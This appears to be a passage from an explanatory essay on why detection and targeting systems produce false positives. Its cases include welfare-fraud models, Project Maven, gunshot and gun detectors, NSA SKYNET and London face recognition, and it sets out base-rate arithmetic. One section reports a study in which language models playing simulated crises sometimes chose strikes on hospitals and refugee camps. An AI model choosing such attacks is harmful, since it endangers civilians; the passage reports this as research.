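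Such a test can even favour the worse model. A second model might raise the same alerts except for the 135 that match wrong labels. It would raise 865 alerts, 765 of them correct, so its true and measured precision would both be 88.4%. The first model's measured precision is 90%, so a buyer who trusts the labels will choose it and get 135 more false positives.

The hospital software passed a test of this kind. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, so the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only when they compared the scores with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings.

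A larger test set with the same labels would not have revealed it. Developers need new labels based on better evidence, though not necessarily many. If they thoroughly investigated a random 200 of the 1,000 alerts, their estimate of precision would usually be within six percentage points of the truth, close enough to tell 76.5% from 90%.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to remove bias of this kind from Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Guo and Geiger's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describe the attempt. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. The model used 15 features of each application, none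 of which explicitly referred to gender or ethnic background. But its labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that caseworkers' judgements of what was "investigation worthy" were partly subjective.

The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff then re-examined the applications it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. This share was 30% higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one.

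To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for the remaining applications. The difference between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared, but a gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

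In the summer of 2023 the city used the model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than others. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased but were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem. The city shelved the project that November, and the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use.

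The excess of investigations probably came from a threshold that was set too low, since more than half of the training applications had a positive label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. A higher threshold could have fixed this, but Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversal of the bias. Reweighting had changed how much each label counted, without correcting any of them, until a single measure came out nearly equal on one set of applications, and the result did not carry over to the next set. The city ran the journalists' tests itself for privacy reasons and could not fully reproduce its earlier results, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the bias.

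### Language models and their sources

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word in large collections of text. Nobody has to label the examples at this stage, because the right answer is the word the writer used. The text can still contain past judgements about who is dangerous, so one might expect a model to treat some parts of the world as more violent than others.

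Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested this in 90 simulated crises with three general-purpose models that newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed nations over 14 turns and chose from 30 actions, from diplomacy to air strikes. Only the location of the scenario varied, between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Each model played ten simulations in each region.

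All three models sometimes attacked civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini-2.5 did so in about one in six simulations and LLaMA-3.1 in two out of three, but the region made no detectable difference. Region did affect how often some models struck dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many of these strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. The differences for GPT-4o were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

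A direct test found no significant difference between the models in regional bias, so the results don't show that two of the models are biased by region and the third is not. With ten simulations per model and region, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Drinkall warns that the scenario and the list of actions, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged aggression. The study did not compare the models with human players or trace the regional differences to the training text.

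A language model can also repeat a false claim that was never in its training data. GANNET SituationHub compiles situation reports for aid agencies. Mahanta and Johnson explain in *Beyond the algorithm* that it retrieves passages from a collection of sources and has a language model summarise them. After an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, the system automatically took in media that reviewers later identified as government propaganda. The propaganda resembled ordinary crisis reporting and reached the draft analysis. The Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed it during a manual review, and staff at Data Friendly Space, which runs the system, removed it before it could influence aid decisions.

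Retraining the model would not have solved this problem, because the fault lay in the sources. People had already selected which sources the system could use, but that was not enough. The operator, who provided this account, did not report how many other misleading items the reviewers missed.

### Are biased models easier to correct than biased people?

Defenders of such systems reply that human decisions carry the same bias, and that using a model at least makes it measurable. There is some support for this from Amsterdam, where the city compared the model with its existing process and found that caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. Testers can also run a model on thousands of old cases, change the label and run it again, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, which is impossible with a caseworker's intuition.

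The reply holds only if the testers have evidence unaffected by the old decisions, such as the blood tests in the hospital study. They also need to check some cases that the old process ignored, preferably chosen at random, and to know which group each person belongs to. Where officials knew things that the files omit, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* can give only a range of possible answers about how people and models compare. A single answer requires assuming that, among cases with the same file, the choice of which to check was unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of being checked.

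Governments can also miss bias in their models because they don't test for it. Rotterdam, which had a similar welfare model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

These conditions are harder to meet in military use. Blanchard and Bruun argue that AI can make bias more difficult to scrutinise, because many parties contribute to the data, companies keep their systems secret, and faster decisions leave less time to notice a mistake. An army could still have a second team of analysts relabel a random sample of old cases, including people whom the first team had cleared. The second team would use fuller evidence and would not see the original labels. If the army tests the model only against the original labels, it measures how well the model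 imitates the first team.

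## Noise, clutter and concealment

Even a model trained on complete, correctly labelled data can only use what its sensor records. A tank behind a hedge in the rain may be hard to distinguish from a tractor in the image. Poor input causes both missed targets and false positives.

### How noise produces false positives

On clear days, a hypothetical tank detector gives tanks an average score of 3 and clutter (rocks, sheds, lorries and everything else in view) an average of 0. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie within one point of the average. To detect 90% of the tanks, the army has to set the alert threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the tanks' average, at 1.72, because 90% of a bell curve lies above that point. About 4% of the clutter also scores above 1.72 and raises a false alert.

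Then the sensor becomes noisy. Random errors raise some scores and lower others, which doubles both standard deviations to 2 but leaves the averages unchanged. The operators now have three bad options.

| | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1.72 | 90% | 4% |
| Noise, threshold unchanged | 1.72 | 74% | 20% |
| Noise, detection rate restored | 0.44 | 90% | 41% |
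| Noise, false positive rate restored | 3.44 | 41% | 4% |

For a detection rate of 90%, the general formula is

*false positive rate = 1 − Φ(d/σ − 1.28)*

Here d is the distance between the two averages, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Only the ratio of d to σ matters, so halving d has the same effect as doubling σ.

Fog tends to halve the distance between the average scores of tanks and clutter. It washes out contrast and may lower the tanks' average score to 1.5 without widening the spread of scores. If the crew leaves the threshold unchanged, the false positive rate stays at 4% but the detection rate drops to 41%. The crew sees few alerts and may conclude that the valley is empty. If they know about the fog and lower the threshold until they detect 90% of the tanks again, 41% of the clutter raises an alert.

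Look-alike objects cause false positives even on a clear day. Suppose one object in twenty is a crane lorry or a digger, and these score 2.5 on average. At the original threshold, 78% of them raise an alert, and the overall false positive rate rises from 4% to about 8%. Testing at a site without these vehicles would not have shown this increase.

### What spoils a picture

Darkness makes camera images noisier. A camera counts particles of light, and the random variation in a count of N particles is about √N, so cutting the light to a quarter halves the signal-to-noise ratio. Infrared cameras detect heat and work at night, but around dawn and dusk a parked vehicle can be almost the same temperature as the ground. Radar works through cloud and darkness, but its images are grainy and harder for people and models to read.

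Cameras capture less detail of objects that are farther away. A tank seven metres long spans 70 pixels if each pixel shows 10 centimetres of ground, but only seven if each shows a metre. At seven pixels, the gun barrel is thinner than a single pixel and blends into its surroundings. Compression, which shrinks video so that a drone can transmit it, discards fine detail first and can add false edges. A tree that covers the turret hides the part that best distinguishes the tank.

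Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created a standard test of image damage called ImageNet-C. They took a well-known collection of everyday photographs and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and compression, each at five strengths. Newer networks made fewer errors overall than older ones, but they lost about as much of their accuracy when the pictures got worse. In the same year, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues ran a similar test on detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them. On damaged pictures, the detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their original performance. Training on pictures with altered textures recovered a substantial part of the loss. Both results are now dated, and a current detector trained on more varied pictures may lose less.

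### What the Maven figures measure

The best-known military figures come from the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that has developed models to find objects in drone and satellite images since 2017. In Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast about her work, the presenter says that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time and Maven "closer to sixty percent". Experts had told Manson that Maven's accuracy could fall as low as 30% when there was snow or cloud in the image, or when the system searched for a new type of object.

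The numbers have changed in retelling. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article on a New York Times report, still applies them to tanks and gives 30% for snow. By 2026, Military Times was describing them as Pentagon data on how well Maven identifies objects overall, with a rate "below 30%" in adverse conditions. The podcast supports a narrower claim about one kind of vehicle, and its lowest figure comes from unnamed experts.

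The podcast also does not explain what "correctly identify" means. If 60% is a detection rate, Maven missed four tanks in ten, and the figure does not measure false positives. Four alerts in ten were wrong if it is precision. The podcast does not give the number of images or specify whether the soldiers and the software looked at the same ones, so the 24-point gap is a rough indication at best.

Other published figures do not show a trend, because the objects, cameras and software differed each time. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported on a trial in the Middle East in which software identified people, cars and types of building in video from a small drone. It was right about 60% of the time a few days into the trial and about 80% just over a week into it, after several updates. *How the U.S. Military Learned to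 Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in Somalia, where the early models were also used. That is a precision below 50%, and it is the only one of these figures that clearly describes false positives. Given these differences, accuracy of 60% in both 2017 and 2024 does not mean that Maven failed to improve.

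No newer accuracy figure seems to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has run most of Maven since 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no number. Its then director, Frank Whitworth, told Defense One (2025) that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80%. He attributed this partly to better models, but faster detections can still be wrong.

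The models probably perform worse in snow and cloud for two different reasons. Much of the American military's imagery came from the Middle East, so the models were trained on few snowy images, and adding more could help. Retraining cannot help when cloud hides a tank from the camera, because the tank does not appear in the image.

The army did retrain its models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the early models in Ukraine were not adapted to snow or to tanks. The Americans collected more satellite pictures, used the long columns of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as examples, and asked technology companies for better models overnight. According to Bloomberg, Maven's software platform was improved more than 50 times in the first ten months. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps, describes soldiers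 who noticed that a model was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. This remedy depended on soldiers being able to see that something was wrong, and neither account gives the models' accuracy before and after the changes.

Small disturbances can also make a model miss an object. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that the first models examined each video frame separately and recognised an object in some frames but not in others. This made the markings on the screen flicker, and the analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the software. They tried again after help from a specialist, and during a live raid a model spotted a person in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. A model that produces many false positives can still find something that people miss. Later, when the Pentagon tried to put Maven's models on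 small unmanned boats, spray on the lens sometimes made the models lose track of a ship.

Officials told Manson that they would accept more such errors at sea, where a missed shot hits water, than in a city. Some envisage declaring a stretch of sea hostile once civilian ships have had time to leave, after which software would only need to detect that something is there. The errors would matter less only if the civilian ships had left, because a fishing boat that missed the warning due to a broken radio would look like any other target.

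### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy deliberately disguises the objects that matter, whereas bad weather affects everything in a scene. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate, not a test result, though he has little commercial reason to understate how well the technology works. He expects automatic targeting to work well in massive offensives, when vehicles drive in the open. His company and the other Ukrainian drone makers that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to a human operator.

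Camouflage mainly causes false negatives, but it can increase false positives indirectly. If nets and branches lower the tanks' average score to 1.5, they have the same effect as fog. A commander who is losing men to hidden tanks has a strong reason to lower the threshold, and the extra alerts will include farm vehicles and sheds.

A decoy is the opposite of camouflage, a harmless object made to score highly as a target. It only has to imitate what the sensor measures. A painted wooden gun may fool a camera, but a decoy also needs a heat source to fool an infrared sensor and must reflect like metal to fool radar. Armies build decoys to make the enemy waste missiles, and a strike on an inflatable tank in an empty field does no other harm. If the decoy stands beside a farmhouse, the false positive endangers the people inside.

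### Gunshots and a crisp packet

Gunshot detection shows how hard it is to count false positives even in peacetime. ShotSpotter, the best-known system in the United States, uses microphones on roofs and poles. When several pick up a bang, the software works out the location from the differences in arrival time and estimates whether the sound was a gunshot or clutter, such as fireworks or a backfiring car. A company employee listens to the recording before the police receive an alert.

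Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021) examined 50,176 gunshot alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. New York City's Comptroller (2024) reviewed several months of alerts, including June 2023, a typical month in which officers responded to 940. They confirmed a shooting in 13% of cases, judged 5% unfounded, and could not tell whether there had been a shooting in the remaining 82%.

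These percentages do not measure precision, because police cannot always confirm a real shot. Someone can fire into the air and leave with the gun, and officers who arrive minutes later may find no casings in the dark. Precision in New York that month was between 13%, if none of the unresolved alerts were real shots, and 95%, if all of them were. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, has claimed 97% accuracy, but that figure relies on police departments to report errors. Officers who find nothing have little reason to file a report, and they usually do not know whether the alert was wrong.

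The audits show how often an alert leads to something the police can use. In Chicago, officers expecting an armed person went to about ten alleged shootings for every one that left evidence.

A clearer false positive occurred at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was sitting outside after football practice with an empty crisp packet. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which analyses footage from the school's security cameras, identified the packet as a gun. Allen later said he had been holding it with two hands and one finger out. In a small, grainy image of a distant person, a crumpled dark object held that way may well resemble a pistol.

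Omnilert then forwarded the image to the school district's safety staff, who decided that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and reported the matter to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Around 20 minutes after Allen finished his crisps, several police cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon.

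The safety staff recognised the mistake, so human review had worked. But the alert and its cancellation went out separately, and only the alert reached the police. Omnilert conceded that the packet was a false positive but maintained that the system had worked as intended. The district's superintendent likewise argued that the program was supposed to raise an alert so that people could check it. By that standard, any false positive that someone reviews counts as a success.

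The same company's software had missed a real gun nine months earlier, when a pupil shot a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school district said the gunman was too far from the cameras for the software to recognise the weapon. A lower threshold might have helped, but it would also have produced more alerts like the one in Baltimore County.

### Why confidence stays high

Operators can rely on a model to report low confidence when the picture is bad only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten alerts with a stated confidence of 90% should be correct.

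Assume that the invented tank detector turns its scores into confidence correctly on clear days, when half of the objects it examines are tanks. The bell curves then give

*log-odds of a tank = (3 × score − 4.5) / σ²*

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the object is a tank divided by the chance that it is not. On a clear day σ is 1, so a score of 3 means log-odds of 4.5 and a confidence of 99%. With noise, σ is 2, and the same score means log-odds of about 1.1 and a chance of only 75%. Unless someone changes the formula, the screen still shows 99%. Among clutter, a displayed confidence of at least 99% used to occur about once in 800 objects, and with noise it occurs once in 15.

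Large networks also tend to be overconfident. Most of them end with a formula called softmax, which turns the scores for the possible classes into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, a lead of 2.2 points becomes 90%, and a lead of 4.6 points becomes 99%. During training, widening the correct class's lead reduces the measured error even when the answer is already right, so the leads grow larger than the network's accuracy justifies. The formula does not lower the percentages when a picture is strange.

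Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that a simple correction is often enough on familiar data. Developers divide all scores by one number, the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-back examples. A temperature of 2 would turn the 90% into 75%. But the correct temperature depends on the conditions, and in the tank example it is four times as high in noise as on a clear day. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested such corrections on increasingly corrupted pictures and found that calibration got worse as the damage grew. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks held up better but did not solve the problem. The Air Force program that reported 90% confidence and was right about a quarter of the time was an extreme case of this failure.

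### Combining sensors

A second sensor adds information, so it can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which changing the threshold cannot do. If the army averages the scores of two sensors whose errors are independent, the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.41. At a detection rate of 90%, the false positive rate then drops from 41% to 20%. With four such sensors, it returns to 4%.

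Sensors rarely fail independently, however. The same cloud can obscure the view of two cameras on a drone, and the same shadow can appear in successive frames of a video. If the errors of two sensors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the false positive rate only to 33%. Combining sensors that work differently therefore helps more. Maven uses radar, infrared and other wavelengths outside visible light, an NGA official told Bloomberg. A decoy then has to match the real object's shape, heat and reflection at the same time.

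A large number of sources can make an identification seem more reliable than it is. According to Manson, 179 data feeds go into the Maven Smart System. If several of them repeat the same satellite picture or the same old record, their agreement adds no evidence.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

Developers can also have the system calculate a second score that measures how much an input differs from the training data. One method measures the distance between the new picture's features and those of the nearest training pictures. If that distance exceeds a set limit, the system warns its user that the input is unfamiliar. This could have helped with the first snow in Ukraine, or with a type of vehicle absent from the training data.

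The additional score needs its own threshold and is sometimes wrong. If it reacts to every change in the light, operators will start to ignore it. It is weakest against a deliberate opponent, because good camouflage makes a tank look like bushes and a good decoy looks like a tank, and both are familiar to the model.

### Declining to answer

A system can withhold a classification when an object's score falls between two thresholds, rather than label every object "tank" or "not a tank". The submarine software in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* does something similar when it cannot clearly classify a whaler and prompts an officer for help.

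On a clear day, the invented tank detector could label objects scoring above 1.72 as tanks and those scoring below 1.28 as clutter. It would misclassify about 4% of each group and leave another 6% unclassified. To keep the error rate at 4% in noise, the army would have to raise the upper threshold to 3.44 and lower the other to −0.44, which would leave 54% of objects unclassified. Someone would have to examine those objects, presumably using the same poor pictures.

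Worse, the system does not adjust the thresholds by itself. If they stay where they were on the clear day, the noisy system still declines to answer only about 7% of the time, but its error rate rises to 20% in each group. Operators see almost the same number of unanswered cases as before and have no sign that the answers they do get are much less reliable.

Conformal prediction sets such limits with a mathematical guarantee. It returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the right label in, say, at least 90% of cases. Developers first run the trained model on examples that were not used to train it, for instance 99 pictures of vehicles. For each picture they record an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. They then find the 90th-lowest score. If it is 0.7, the system lists every label to which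 the model gives a probability of at least 0.3 for any new picture. If the model gives "tank" 55%, "lorry" 35% and "bus" 10%, the system lists tank and lorry, and a person has to decide between them.

The guarantee comes from ranking the values. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99 others, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the right label. This holds for any model and does not assume a bell curve, but a bad model will produce large sets.

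The guarantee assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new picture with any of the 99 test pictures would not change the probabilities. Fog breaks this assumption. If all the test pictures show clear weather, a foggy one is more likely to rank near the top, and the chance that its set contains the right label falls below 90% by an unknown amount. In the tank example, a threshold that 90% of tanks exceed on clear days gives this type of guarantee for tanks alone, and noise reduces the share that exceed it to 74%.

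Even without fog, the 90% is an average over all pictures, so results on rare views can still be poor. Developers can obtain separate guarantees by running the procedure for each group of pictures, provided they have enough examples of each group and can tell which one a new picture belongs to.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a version of conformal prediction that adjusts itself. When a set of possible labels misses the right one, the system makes the next sets larger, and after each success it makes them slightly smaller. Over a long period, the error rate settles at the chosen level, however the data change. The method suits forecasts of share prices or electricity demand, where the right answer is known the next day. To use it for targeting, an army would have to find out soon after each alert what the object was, even if it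 decided not to attack.

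## Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

Noise and clutter raise the false positive rate, but even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alerts if it searches for something rare. Suppose an army screens the phone records of one million people to find 1,000 members of an armed group, using software with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The software correctly flags 900 members, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,000 people, or 9,990 non-members. Only about 8% of the 10,890 people flagged belong to the group. The 1% is a share of all the non-members screened, not of the people flagged, and there are so many non-members that even 1% of them far outnumber the members found.

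### How precision depends on the base rate

Let D be the detection rate, F the false positive rate and B the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everyone the system examines. Targets who raise an alert make up D × B of the whole population, and non-targets who raise one make up F × (1 − B). Precision is the targets' share of all these alerts:

*precision = (D × B) / (D × B + F × (1 − B))*

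This is a form of Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. It is often easier to use as a ratio:

*correct alerts / false alerts = B / (1 − B) × D / F*

In the example, a member is 90 times as likely as a civilian to trigger an alert (D / F = 90% / 1%). But civilians outnumber members by 999 to 1, so the list still contains about eleven civilians for every member. The same software's precision varies greatly with the base rate.

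| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

To make half of the alerts correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the army would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.09%. To make 90% of them correct, it would have to cut the rate to about 0.01%.

### Why a balanced test hides the problem

Developers often test a model on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, since a realistic mix would require a million records to include 1,000 members. In a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 civilians, the army's software raises 900 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so its precision is 98.9%. In use, its precision will be about 8%. To avoid overestimating precision, developers can take only the detection rate and the false positive rate from the test and put them into the formula with a realistic base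 rate.

The test also needs far more civilians. As with Idemia's perfect face recognition result, an improved version that raises no false alerts on the 1,000 civilians could still have a false positive rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, 999,000 civilians would trigger about 3,000 false alerts, and precision would be only 23%.

Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. A program that never raised an alert would classify 99.9% of the million people correctly, compared with 99% for the original software.

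Computer security has the same problem. In *Packet2Vec* (2020), a classifier for detecting attacks in network traffic could find 98.8% of the malicious traffic, but at that setting about 94% of its alerts were false, or roughly 16 false alerts for each correct one. That may be tolerable if an analyst can dismiss the false alerts in seconds without harming anybody.

### What a second check adds

The army could have analysts review all 10,890 names before it acts. Suppose they approve 85% of the real members and 5% of the civilians on the list. That leaves 765 members and about 500 civilians. Precision rises to about 60%, but the army misses another 135 members.

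Now suppose the analysts look at the same phone records as the software. They still approve 85% of the members, but they also approve 80% of the civilians, because the calls and journeys that raised the software's score look suspicious to them too. About 7,990 civilians remain on the list, and precision is just under 9%, almost unchanged after thousands of hours of review.

By Bayes' rule, analysts' checks multiply the ratio of correct to false alerts by the analysts' approval rate for real targets divided by their approval rate for false ones. When analysts have good independent evidence and approve 85% of real targets and 5% of false ones, the ratio is multiplied by 17. When they repeat the software's mistakes and approve 80% of false targets, it is multiplied by only 1.06. The analysts may be equally skilled in both cases.

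These approval rates depend on which civilians an army tests. Analysts who wrongly approve 5% of randomly chosen civilians may approve a much higher share of the civilians on the list, because the software has already selected those with the most suspicious records. A second source is useful if it would probably distinguish a civilian from a fighter even when their phone records look alike. If a man's frequent trips to a border town raised the alert, more data about the trips will help little, but his employer's delivery schedule might show that he was there for work.

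### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold also improves precision, but the system then misses more targets. The table below continues the example, again using bell curves of equal width, as in the tank example, for the scores of members and civilians.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 97.5% | 5% | 975 | 49,950 | 2% |
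| Original | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 698 | 999 | 41% |
| Very high | 46% | 0.01% | 456 | 100 | 82% |

Suppose the army uses the very high threshold and headquarters asks for three times as many names. Lowering the threshold to "high" adds 1,141 names, of which 899 are false. Only 21% of the new names are correct, compared with 41% of the whole list. Lowering it again to the original threshold adds another 9,193 names, of which about 2% are correct.

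Demand for targets therefore leads staff to lower the threshold, which adds ever weaker cases to the list. Israeli intelligence officers have reportedly described such pressure in connection with Lavender. Even if the threshold stays the same, precision falls during a campaign. Once the army has captured half of the members, the base rate has halved, and precision drops from 8% to about 4%. A headquarters that judges its staff by the number of new targets will then want to lower the threshold, although it should raise it.

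The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a commander considers wrongly attacking a civilian nine times as bad as failing to attack a fighter, he should act only on alerts that have at least a 90% chance of being correct. Each alert must meet that standard individually. Even at the very high threshold, where alerts have an average 82% chance of being correct, a person whose score is barely above the threshold has only about a 50% chance of being a member.

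### SKYNET

In the early 2010s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to identify al-Qaeda couriers from their phone use. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides dated June 2012 and leaked three years later, describes a search through about 55 million phone identifiers, or "selectors", in Pakistan, which probably belonged to fewer people. The model used 80 features of each phone's calls and movements.

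The researchers had only seven known courier phones. They left out one at a time, trained the model to distinguish the other six from ordinary phones, and tested whether it could find the missing one. They also tested it on 100,000 random phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. At a threshold where the model missed half of the couriers, it flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The researchers then added phones that appeared in intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and had "interesting" travel patterns. The share of random phones flagged fell to 0.008%.

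On 55 million selectors, a false-alarm rate of 0.18% would mean about 99,000 false alerts, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated, and a rate of 0.008% would still mean 4,400. Nobody knew how many couriers there were. If they used 1,000 of the phones, the better model would find 500 of them, and about 10% of its alerts would be correct. If they used 100, about 1% would be correct.

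Both error rates are also rough estimates. The 0.008% rate represents eight phones among 100,000 selectors, and half of the known couriers is three or four. With so few couriers, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The additional training data made the results slightly worse on another measure, based on how high the left-out couriers ranked.

The choice of non-targets also affected accuracy. In initial experiments, an earlier, simpler model had error rates of 10% to 20%. It did much worse when the researchers compared the couriers' phones with phones seen in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, presumably because their users lived more like couriers.

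The agency may not have followed up every alert. It ranked the selectors and found that 21 of the top 500 were already "tasked", which apparently means it was monitoring them. Random selection would have produced fewer than one, so the model had learned something. But 21 out of 500 is not its precision, because some of the monitored phones may not have belonged to couriers, and some of the others may have. It is also unclear whether the agency excluded the phones used for training. If it did not, the model may have ranked some of the 21 highly because it was trained on them.

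The highest-scoring phone among those that travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan. The Intercept (2015) identified him as Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and also lists his employer. A reporter who travels to meet militants may leave much the same trail as a courier, and the two would be hard to distinguish even with more phone data.

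The usual reply to such calculations is that the output was a set of leads for analysts, not a list of people to attack. A second NSA presentation, which The Intercept published on the same day, supports this. It lists the courier models as one of many tools and describes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the results. Neither presentation shows that a high score led to a strike. A precision of a few per cent can help analysts decide whom to investigate, though investigation can also harm an innocent person.

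The reply depends on the quality of the investigation, however. Most of the follow-up steps in the second presentation use phone data again. Analysts look for shared contacts, swapped handsets and phones that were near the same mast at the same time. These checks add some information, but a journalist who regularly meets militants could look suspicious on all of them. The analysts may have had informants or other sources that do not appear in the slides. How the NSA used or changed the system after 2012 is not public.

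### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police also use live face recognition to search for rare targets, with much better precision than the Essex force. In the year to September 2025, their cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to the technology in the same period. Another police statement gives 12 false alerts, possibly for a different twelve months. No later annual report had appeared when Biometric Update published *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* in 2026.

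If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, precision was at least 962 out of 972, or 99%. There was one arrest for roughly every 3,000 faces, so the base rate was not high, and wanted people may have been rarer than the members in the invented example. But the false positive rate was about one in 300,000, or 3,000 times lower than 1%.

This is partly because the watchlist is short. It contains about 17,000 people, and the police compile it less than 24 hours before each deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). If false matches grew in proportion to the length of the list, comparing the same passers-by with all 19 million photographs in the national database would produce about 11,000 false alerts a year instead of ten.

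The pictures are also good. Most of those on the list are custody photographs, and Reuters reports that images from CCTV are not accurate enough to use. The cameras film people at places the police have chosen, and few passers-by try to hide their faces. The police can also set a strict threshold, because if the system misses a wanted person, they are no worse off than they would be without the camera. Finally, an officer can stop anyone who triggers an alert and ask for identification, which is evidence independent of the face.

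Two later trials, both using software from the Japanese company NEC, show how much results still depend on the base rate. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026) reports the results from fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Its *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* describes the British Transport Police's trial at London railway stations.

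| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests from alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| Railway stations | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The false positive rates were almost the same, but precision was above 99% in Croydon and zero at the stations, where the only alert was false. Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist passed through the stations, or the system may have missed those who did. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

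None of the London figures gives the detection rate, because the police do not know how many people on the list walked past unrecognised. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) also omits the people missed, though it records the faces seen, the size of the watchlist and several types of alert. It has a separate column for "true" alerts that remain unconfirmed. On one day in December 2025, this column held two of the 15 alerts, and none counted as false. In London, too, officers decide which alerts were false, so the count depends on their judgement.

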